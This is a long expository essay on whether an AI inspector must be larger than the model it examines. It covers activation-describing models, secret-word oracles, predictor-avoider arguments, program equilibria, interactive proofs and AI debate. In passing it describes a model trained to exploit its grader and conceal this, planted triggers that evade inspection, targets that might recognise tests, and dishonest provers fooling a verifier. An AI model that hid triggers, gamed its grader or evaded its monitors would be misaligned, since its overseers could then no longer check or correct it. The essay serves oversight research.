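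A good score does not guarantee a true description. The training rewards any text that lets the second model rebuild the activation, even if nobody else could understand it. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both models on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

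The descriptions still contain many invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the model named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. People most want to know what the target was planning, but they can't check claims about that against the text, as they can with claims about what the text says.

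Some of those claims have held up in other tests. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The couplet then ended differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". In another test, AI agents investigated a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and to conceal this. Agents with these descriptions could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data. Agents with earlier tools could not do this reliably.

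This kind of inspection is slow because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Describing one activation therefore takes roughly 500 times as much compute as the target spends on one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Inspectors larger than the target

In the best-known experiment with a larger inspector, published in May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was strongly active and briefly described what they had in common. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on this test, and the vast majority scored poorly. More capable explainers did better on average, but descriptions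 written by people also scored poorly. The neurons themselves may have been the problem, because no short description can be accurate for a neuron that takes part in many unrelated features, however large the inspector is.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of size in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe the activations of one target, Llama-3.1-8B. As in OpenAI's experiment, they scored a description by how well it predicts activity. A separate model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the described direction will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

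Suppose the text is "She left Paris today" and the actual activity on the four words is 0, 1, 8 and 1. Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a score of 99. Given "words about time", it might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which gives a score of −27.

The models learned from features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Li and colleagues then tested them on unseen features and on whole activations, a kind of input absent from their training. The table also shows how similar each model's activations are to the target's on the same text.

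| Inspector | Similarity to the target | Score on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | Same model | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (close relative) | 97% | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the target after chat training) | 85% | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 21% | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | Not given | 39.5 | 12.6 |
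| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Untrained copy, best of five tries | Same model | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | Does not apply | 33.7 | 38.9 |

On whole activations, the 70-billion-weight model did far worse than a copy of the target, which has about a ninth as many weights. One reason is that the large model's activations contain 8,192 numbers and the target's contain 4,096, so it needs a converter between the two. The large model scored 12.6 when the converter started from random values, and 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained the converter to turn the target's activations into approximations of the large model's activations on the same text.

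The last two rows suggest that the large model's problem was mostly translation. An untrained copy of the target beat it on whole activations, and so did a method that just looks up the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. On new features, where training had covered the same kind of input, the aligned large model did as well as the copy. A larger inspector may therefore be able to catch up if it gets enough of the right training, but its size gave it no advantage in this experiment.

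These scores are also rough. The human-readable labels used as the right answers scored only 43.3, less than the copy's descriptions. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the copy's worst-rated descriptions and judged that the low ratings were more often due to poor labels than to mistakes by the copy.

### Describing only the difference

The table is easier to understand if we count only what an inspector has to add to what it already contains. This is the conditional complexity K(B|A), the length of the shortest program that produces B when A is available. If A and B have a lot in common, K(B|A) can be small even if K(B) is very large.

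Fine-tuning provides a good example. Let A be the original model and B a version fine-tuned to keep a secret. A typical matrix in the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing them all separately, developers often train a low-rank adapter, which leaves the matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W + PQ

Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64 for their oracles. At that rank, P is 4,096 by 64 and Q is 64 by 4,096, so together they hold 524,288 numbers, one thirty-second as many as W. Adapters for all the matrices in the layers of a model with Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions hold about 168 million numbers, or 2.7 billion bits. Even if neither model can be compressed, K(B|A) is therefore at most about 2.7 billion bits, compared with 128 billion for the whole file.

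Torrielli and colleagues point out that an oracle and a target of this kind share all their weights except for two adapters. Storing both would take about 16.7 gigabytes, whereas two unrelated models of this size would take 32. An inspector like this doesn't need to represent the whole target, because it already contains nearly all of it.

The copy in Li and colleagues' experiment also needed less training than Qwen3-8B. With less than 1 per cent of the training features, the copy reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen3-8B reached between 24 and 66 per cent of its own, lower final scores.

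An inspector may be unable to use what it shares with the target, even when K(B|A) is small. Shuffling the order of the 4,096 numbers passed between the target's layers, and rearranging the weights to match, would produce a copy with exactly the same outputs. Writing down the shuffle takes only about 43,000 bits, so K(B|A) would be tiny, but the two sets of activations would look unrelated until someone worked out the order. Qwen3-8B and the large Llama model may likewise share much more with the target than the similarity figures indicate, in a form that nobody yet knows how to match up.

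Describing only the difference between two models also leaves what they share unexplained. In 2025, Avichal Goel and colleagues trained models to describe in words what an adapter does to the model it modifies. Such a description could reveal a secret added in fine-tuning. But if the original model already contained the secret, the adapter would not contain it, and an inspector that looked only at the adapter would miss it.

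### Does a model have privileged knowledge of itself?

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own workings better than other models can. They found the same pattern in two other tasks. In one, they replaced part of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the inspector predicted whether and how the answer would change. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 54 per cent of the time. In the other task, the inspector predicted how an answer would change if a hint added to the question were removed. Qwen was right about itself 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Llama.

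Much of this advantage may come from the inspector's similarity to the target rather than from any special access a model has to itself. Llama-3-8B, the target's close relative, described the target's activations as well as a copy of the target did. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 2 9B as the target, its chat-trained version scored 57 for describing features, while a copy of the target scored 43. In the Paris and Rome task, Qwen3-8B was right about itself 60 per cent of the time even when it was not given the replaced activations, which was better than Llama-3.1-8B did with them. A copy tends to answer questions as the target does, so it can probably use its own answers to predict the target's.

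Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for privileged knowledge in ordinary explanations, without access to activations. They asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The study measured how much the explanation reduced the predictors' error rate. If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, their error rate falls from 20 to 14 per cent, a reduction of 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

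They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanation contains something an outsider's does not, though some of the advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning before they explain. The effect is also small, since the outsider's explanation gave at least 88 per cent of the benefit of the model's own in every family.

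Size made no consistent difference to these explanations. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family explained themselves better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. Even leading models gave some badly misleading explanations. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the men and women changed places. Around 6 to 9 per cent of leading models' explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

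The oracles are poor at stating how reliable their answers are, which is further evidence against privileged self-knowledge, at least of a kind that models can put into words. Torrielli and colleagues recovered some of the missing information by measuring the probability the oracle gave to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of having it write a number. The oracle's internal state evidently held some information about its reliability that its written answers left out. An outside program that reads those probabilities can therefore estimate an oracle's reliability more accurately than the oracle's written ratings do.

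### From one activation to the whole network

None of these inspectors, whatever its size, has explained a whole network. Naming one secret word out of a vocabulary of 100,000 provides about 17 bits of information. That word can be what a regulator needs, but it is a tiny part of what the target contains and does not show how the target chooses its hints. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle gives answers without showing the mechanism behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their descriptions cannot reveal the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers.

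These inspectors also can detect only what is active on the prompts someone has tried. The models with secret words were trained on those words so often that Bersia and Gaintseva could find traces on some prompts unrelated to the game. A password that only one prompt in 10⁵⁰ brings out might leave no trace on any other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

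More descriptions might not explain the target's computation either. Each of Anthropic's pairs of models reads a single layer, so covering the example target's 32 layers would take 32 pairs, which would write about 16,000 tokens of description for every token of text. A reader would have a very long and partly invented record of what the target represents at each layer, but would still have to work out how the target turns one layer's representations into the next layer's.

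## Can two equally powerful systems predict each other?

None of the targets in those experiments could react to its inspector. A system that can work out its inspector's prediction might do something else, so even a complete description of the system may not be enough to predict it. The intuition that an inspector must be larger looks strongest here, because two equals could each keep trying to outguess the other.

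Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor can foresee all of its own future, even if exact laws fix everything that happens. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes two obstacles in Popper's argument, one physical and one based on Gödel's theorem. The Gödel argument concerns whether a computer can predict its own answer to a mathematical question it cannot settle. This is not very convincing, because the computer could print an easily predicted error message whenever it met such a question. Popper's other point is more useful. Once a system learns about its predictor, its behaviour depends partly on what the predictor does, so the two form one larger system and the predictor has to predict itself.

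### Scriven's avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, sharpened the problem by supposing that someone wants to be unpredictable. In one example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. The agent could have avoided this by keeping the prediction secret. But secrecy does not help if the driver can work out the prediction unaided, and Scriven's proof concerns this case.

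The two people are a predictor and an avoider. Scriven assumes that the avoider chooses rationally between at least two options, and that surprising the predictor is worth more to the avoider than the difference between the best option and the worst. If fish is worth 5 to the avoider and soup 3, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 2. The avoider must also know all the information the predictor uses and be able to work out what follows from it before choosing.

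If the information implies that the avoider will choose fish, the avoider can work this out too and choose soup, or choose fish if the information implies soup. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. The predictor cannot avoid this by reversing the prediction at the last moment, because the avoider duplicates the final prediction.

The avoider could also choose at random, but with two options the predictor would still guess right half the time. More options lower the predictor's chances. Scriven imagines a country with enough missiles to give one city a 75 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the enemy might attack either of two cities, the defence works 37.5 per cent of the time. With five possible targets, it works 15 per cent of the time.

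Scriven inferred that psychologists will never be able to predict everything that other psychologists do. But he thought someone could explain the avoider's choice exactly after the event, even though nobody could have predicted it. If he is right, an inspector could understand how an avoider works and still fail to predict what it does.

### Can both finish their calculations?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson identified a hidden premise in this proof. If the predictor lacks the time or computing power to finish, its failure shows only that it was too weak. The avoider must also finish, because it has to duplicate the prediction before it can contradict it. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

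Two diagrams illustrate the premise. In each, the vertical axis shows the amount of calculation available to the predictor, and the horizontal axis shows the amount available to the avoider. The predictor finishes in a region towards the upper left, where it has much more calculation available than the avoider, and the avoider finishes in a region towards the lower right. If the premise is true, these regions overlap in the upper right, so both finish when both have enough calculation available. If it is false, the regions never meet, and at every point at least one of the two fails to finish.

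The premise is false in the simplest case, in which each side predicts the other by running a full simulation of it. Let A be the predictor and B the avoider, and let a and b be the work that each does besides the simulation. The total work is

T_A = a + T_B

T_B = b + T_A.

Substituting one equation into the other gives T_A = a + b + T_A, which has no solution if a and b are positive. A simulates B, which simulates A, and the chain never ends. The same happens to a system that tries to predict itself by full simulation, because T = a + T has no solution either.

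Suppose a and b are both 10. If the predictor can do 100 units of calculation and the avoider can do 50, the predictor needs 60 and finishes. If the amounts are reversed, the avoider finishes. If both can do 100, each needs 110 and neither finishes.

A shortcut would change this. If each side could predict the other with 10 units of work plus half of the other's work, both would finish with 20 units each. But then a predictor with perfect information would reach a correct prediction, and an avoider would duplicate that prediction and make it false. The same prediction can't be both correct and false, so no pair of shortcuts can always work for both sides. Lewis and Richardson therefore treat Scriven's argument as a disproof of the Compatibility Premise, which they could find "no reason whatsoever" to accept.

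They think it is easy to accept by accident, because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. Either of two bidders at an auction can outbid the other, but they can't both do it. Similarly, for any avoider there could be a predictor that can do enough calculation to finish, and for any predictor there could be an avoider that can do enough. Scriven needed to show that some avoider could defeat every predictor, and that doesn't follow.

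Scriven could reply that the avoider has no limit and postpones the choice until the calculation is finished. Lewis and Richardson grant that nobody could predict such an avoider. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and when the two meet, neither ever stops calculating unless the Compatibility Premise is true. An unlimited avoider would therefore have to be capable of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

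Their reply seems right, though it leaves a small part of the old intuition intact. When two equals try to outguess each other by simulation, neither finishes, and the predictor has to guess. But to succeed, the predictor needs only slightly more calculation than the avoider has, not more storage or a longer description. The problem does not arise with a stored file of weights, because the file does not react to the predictor.

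### When the prediction becomes known

Extra computing power does not help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction in time for the other side to react. Takács gives an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent machine has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon, and it records its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit detects which button the machine pressed and lights the other bulb. The machine knows exactly how the circuit works but cannot predict correctly, because the circuit responds to the recorded prediction.

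Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that it is not strictly a paradox, since it shows only that a perfect predictor and a working circuit of this kind cannot coexist in this arrangement. Imprecise measurement does not explain the result, because the bulb lights only a minute later, too soon for small errors to grow large.

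Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the cause is the predictor's place in the world. Its prediction is a physical event, which can affect the thing it predicts. An observer outside the universe could foresee both the button and the bulb, because the circuit could not react to that observer's prediction. More generally, let f(P) be what a system does when someone reveals the prediction P to it. The prediction is right only if

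P = f(P).

For the circuit, f(red) is blue and f(blue) is red, so neither prediction satisfies the equation. If the circuit instead lit whichever bulb the machine predicted, both predictions would satisfy it.

The equation can also have a solution when people resist a prediction. Herbert Simon proved that a pollster can sometimes publish an exactly correct election forecast even though voters react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. If the forecast is 54 per cent, the candidate loses two points and gets exactly 54. Scriven replied that this fails if voters' reactions change suddenly. Suppose the candidate would get 52 per cent without a forecast, but loses four points as soon as the forecast exceeds 50. The candidate then gets 48 per cent after any forecast above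 50 and 52 per cent after any other, so every forecast is wrong.

Victor Gijsbers disagreed with Rummens and Cuypers about the observer outside the universe. As Takács reports, Gijsbers argued that an outside observer who calculates predictions is no better off if the system can run the same method. The system can then calculate the prediction itself and do the opposite, without watching a button. Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof that no program can determine which programs stop. That proof uses the same trick as program C, which made every one-hour predictor wrong.

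Turing's proof shows that for every predicting program, some other program defeats it. Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this doesn't mean one program can defeat every predictor. Real systems also have deadlines. If a circuit has to light a bulb at noon whether or not its calculation has finished, a faster predictor that keeps its prediction secret can run a copy of the circuit ahead to noon and see which bulb lights. Rummens replied to Gijsbers in 2024 that the argument from Turing is a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents. That goes too far, since anyone can build a machine that does the opposite of any prediction it is given. However, some predictors could still predict such a machine if it had a deadline.

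### Wolpert's theorems

The physicist David Wolpert proved limits on mutual prediction that hold however much computing power the two sides have. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) uses two functions to describe any device that predicts, observes or remembers. One gives the device's setup, including the question it must answer, and the other gives its yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees a correct answer. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other, so that neither controls which question the other faces.

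Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. He later illustrated this with two people, Bob and Alice, in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017). Someone asks Bob whether Alice is answering yes, while asking Alice whether Bob is answering no. Bob and Alice cannot both be right. If Alice answers yes, a correct Bob also answers yes, which makes Alice wrong. If Alice answers no, a correct Bob also answers no, which again makes Alice wrong.

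The proof does not depend on size, so it applies to two pocket calculators as well as to two supercomputers. It still allows prediction in one direction, so Bob could always be right about Alice as long as Alice is not always right about Bob, even if they are equally powerful. In any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

Wolpert also defines a more demanding ability, strong inference, which resembles a universal computer's ability to run any program. A device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any setup and still correctly answer questions about the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Wolpert writes in his abstract that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, but the theorem rules out only mutual strong inference. A universe could therefore contain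 a chain of devices in which each strongly infers the next.

These results concern guaranteed correctness on every question. Two systems could still predict each other correctly on nearly all questions and fail only on tangled ones like those put to Bob and Alice.

### Prediction as an arms race

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* studies a contest in which a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time in each round, using only the results of earlier rounds. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. Legg's generator, by contrast, always had access to the next guess and could output the opposite.

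Hibbard proved that for any limit on computing time, some predictor wins every round from some point on against any evader that stays within the limit. In round n, this predictor runs all evader programs of up to n bits, discards those that do not match the evader's choices so far, and predicts the choice of the first program left on its list. An evader can use the same method to eventually win every round against any predictor within the limit. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources.

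However, this strategy requires an enormous computing advantage. In round 20, the predictor has to run about two million programs. If the evader's program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor can be sure of including it only after reaching a round with more than 10³⁰¹ programs. A predictor that already has the evader's program needs to run only that program, which takes slightly more computing than the evader uses. Having the opponent's program can therefore help a predictor far more than having a larger computer.

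Hibbard also ran the contest with simple programs that used tables to look up their opponent's past behaviour. Both sides started with tables of the same size, and a side's table grew or shrank as it won or lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. The rules gave winners more resources, which weakens this result as evidence for an arms race. When Hibbard made the players choose at random more often, neither side could keep all the resources.

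An evader that chooses truly at random wins half the rounds against any opponent, however powerful. Hibbard notes that a sufficiently powerful predictor would defeat an evader that only imitates randomness with a formula, but that much power may be unattainable in practice. If the formula is a good cryptographic generator with a secret 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Even at one operation per key, trying them all would take nearly 500 trillion times as much computing as training the 8-billion-weight target. A small evader could therefore still win about half the rounds against a vastly larger predictor, provided that the predictor cannot read the key.

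### Simulations that sometimes stop

Two equally powerful systems can predict each other much better when neither gains from making the other's prediction false. Game theorists study such cases by having players submit programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two rational players who choose independently will both defect and get 1 point each.

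Programs that read each other can avoid this. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It predicts its opponent without simulating anything. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this arrangement is extremely fragile. If two versions of the program differ even slightly, they defect against each other.

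A more flexible program would simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other for ever, for the same reason that the equations for T_A and T_B have no solution. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way out. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately, without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. If c is the work at each level, the expected total is

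T = c + (1 − ε)T,

which has the solution T = c/ε. The chain is therefore 1/ε levels deep on average, counting the original program as the first level. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 levels, and fewer than one chain in 100 goes beyond 44. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the one that simulated it cooperates too, and so on back to the top. Both players always cooperate.

With ε = 0.1, a player who submits a program that always defects gets 1.4 points on average instead of 3, because the opponent cooperates by chance only a tenth of the time. Occasional defection is harder to deter, but with these payoffs nobody can gain by switching to another program as long as ε is at most one third.

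The method needs no insight into how the opponent works, so Cooper and colleagues note that it can handle programs that are hard to interpret. It does have conditions. Each program must be able to run the other, and a simulated program must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in reality. Simulation also has to be cheap. If running the opponent in a simulation takes s times as much work as running it directly, the slowdown multiplies at each level, and the equation becomes

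T = c + (1 − ε)sT.

The expected work is finite only if s(1 − ε) is less than 1. With ε = 0.1, even a 12 per cent slowdown is too much. A language model that simulated its opponent by writing out every operation would have a far larger slowdown.

Larger groups are more difficult. With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε = 0.1, each leads to 1.8 more, and after ten levels there would be about 357 simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates. If the count starts at 3, it can only fall to 2, 1 and 0, so the simulations always end. They also proved that without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve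 every result that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

Two programs can also predict each other by reasoning about their code instead of running it. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates, and defects otherwise. Both programs will cooperate, although the setup looks circular because each program's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

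Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true. The proof system can derive "if S is provable, then S is true" from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and it cooperates too.

The proof of Löb's theorem, like Gödel's, uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". If the system can prove L, it can check that proof and so prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives S. The system can formalize this argument, so it can prove that if L is provable, S is provable too. By the theorem's assumption, it can also prove that if S is provable, S is true. It can therefore prove that if L is provable, S is true. This is L, so the system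 has proved L and therefore S.

This version gives each program unlimited time to look for a proof. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only consider proofs up to a certain length and defect if they find none. The original argument doesn't cover these programs, because a proof of S might exist but be too long for either program to find. Critch's version works if the system can prove, for every sufficiently high limit, that a proof of S within the limit would make S true. The proof of S has to mention the limit, so it gets longer as the limit rises, but only slowly, since even a limit of a million takes only seven digits to write. The proof therefore fits within any high enough limit. Both programs can have the same limit, so neither has to be larger than the other.

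Searching every string of symbols for such a proof would take far too long, so in practice each program would probably need to be given the proof as a certificate to check. Both programs must also rely on a common set of axioms and be able to reason about each other's code. The last condition is a serious obstacle for neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network, and Reluplex had difficulty with some questions about networks of only 300 units.

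Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that a program that simulates its opponent and one that looks for a proof also cooperate with each other in equilibrium. Two systems can therefore predict each other's cooperation even if their code and methods differ.

### The same method in a contest

Simulation works for cooperating programs because the prediction "we both cooperate" stays true when both act on it. Each program also has to predict only one choice, not everything the other might do. Equally powerful systems with conflicting interests could also end their simulations by stopping at random, but this would not help them.

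Suppose a copier wins when the two choices match and a contrarian wins when they differ. With probability 0.1, each chooses 1 immediately. Otherwise the copier simulates the contrarian and copies its choice, and the contrarian simulates the copier and does the opposite. If p and q are their probabilities of choosing 1, then

p = 0.1 + 0.9q

q = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p).

The solution is p ≈ 0.552 and q ≈ 0.503. Because the two systems use separate random numbers, their choices match 50.03 per cent of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would.

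More computing power would not help either side much unless that side could also predict the other's random numbers. If the contrarian's choices came from a fixed calculation instead, a copier with enough extra power to finish that calculation before the deadline could win every round. The contrarian could win every round with almost no computing power if it could wait for the copier to choose first.

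## What can two AI systems of similar size find out about each other?

Two systems that simulate each other may never finish, but they avoid this problem if each works from a file of the other's weights. The file does not run while an inspector studies it, so the inspector can use far more compute to analyze one of the target's answers than the target used to produce it.

### A month's work on one answer

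Suppose the example target writes an answer of 1,000 tokens. At 16 billion operations per token, this takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. The inspector is another network with 8 billion weights, and 1,000 copies of it run for 30 days. At 100 tokens a second each, the copies process 2.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, which takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is 260 million times as many operations as the target used to write its answer, but less than 1 per cent of the number used to train the target.

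With this budget, the inspector could answer many questions about single inputs. It could get a 1,000-token answer from the target to each of 260 million prompts. It could instead read all the target's weights about ten times. If it had a describing model for each of the target's 32 layers, like the ones Anthropic trained, it could describe what every layer represents at every token of about 16,000 answers. Checking every pair of 100 modules would take longer, about ten months.

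The inspector could also test how the target behaves in invented situations, such as one where breaking an agreement would go unnoticed. As with programs that simulate each other, this works only if the target cannot recognise the test.

The copies still could not answer questions about all inputs. They could run the target on all 10 billion two-token prompts in little more than two days, but all three-token prompts would take them almost 1,000 years, and all four-token prompts more than 100 million years.

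Sampling helps only with behaviour that is not too rare. If 260 million randomly chosen everyday prompts never produce the password, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one such prompt in 86 million would produce it. But this gives no assurance about other kinds of prompts.

### Checking a claim by random questions

An inspector that cannot do a calculation may still be able to check another system's result. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*).

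Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether she did. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

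Random questions can also check a claim about every input to a network. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs

x + y − xy.

The prover claims that the outputs for the four possible inputs add up to 3. It first adds the outputs for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, x + 1, to the verifier. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3. It then picks a random number for x, say 7, which makes x + 1 equal to 8.

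Next, the prover sends the network's formula with x fixed at 7, which is 7 − 6y. For y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 7 and 1, which add up to 8, as they should. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and calculates 7 − 6y = −23. Finally, it evaluates the original formula once, at x = 7 and y = 5, and also gets −23.

A prover that claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false formula in the first step. The false formula and the true one describe different straight lines, which meet in at most one point. If the verifier picks a number at random from a million, the false formula therefore has at most a one in a million chance of giving the right value at that number. If it gives a wrong value, the prover has to lie again in the next step and faces the same odds.

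For a formula of this kind with 60 inputs, the verifier needs 60 rounds instead of a run for every combination of input values. ReLU networks need a more elaborate protocol. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check any calculation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take exponentially long.

Interactive proofs let a small inspector use a larger system's work, but the prover still has to do the calculation. With 60 inputs, it has to add up the outputs for every combination, which takes the 37 years of computing that the verifier avoids. Proving in this way that no ten-token prompt reveals the password would take around 10⁶¹ operations, more than either of two peers could do.

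Doubly efficient proofs are more practical because the prover also needs only a moderate amount of compute. A target could use one to convince an inspector that a long answer came from a particular file of weights, and the inspector would need much less compute than it takes to generate the answer again. The inspector would learn nothing about why those weights give that answer.

### Two systems and a weaker judge

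Interactive proofs need a claim with an exact mathematical definition, but whether a contract is fair or a plan is safe depends on human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem fails for calculations that consult a black box, such as human judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed adding a second prover as a remedy in 2018. In their method, called debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

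Suppose system A states the result of a million-step calculation and system B disputes it. A then states the intermediate result at the halfway point. B chooses the half it thinks contains a mistake, and the two repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

In a faster version, A writes out the whole calculation, B points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for a calculation of T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T operations to win, even if the dishonest side has unlimited compute. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with T. An honest system can therefore beat a much larger dishonest one, provided it can carry out the calculation itself.

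Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements on which people disagree. In their example, A reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. A estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree that the study is flawed. If B objects, raters look at only that study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

In this protocol, the number of judgements depends on K, which measures how strongly small changes in the judgements can affect the final result. If K is constant, the number of judgements is too, but it can be very large. The protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when K = 1. A tighter proof might reduce this number, but the protocol is currently far from practical.

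Debate also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Otherwise, a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute. Chen and colleagues add that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Two peers meet the requirement of equal ability, but being the same size does not make either of them truthful.

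Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. Their main method works when a few wrong judgements would not change the result. If errors in 1 per cent of the judgements would not change the result, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1 per cent. A verifier that checks 500 judgements at random would then have an over 99 per cent chance of finding a false one, whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten billion. The method does not work if a single judgement can decide the result, as when the question is whether any of a million answers is dangerous.

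### Training a model to give checkable answers

These theorems assume that the systems follow a protocol exactly. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested a looser version of the idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger prover, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a helpful role and with incorrect solutions in a sneaky role.

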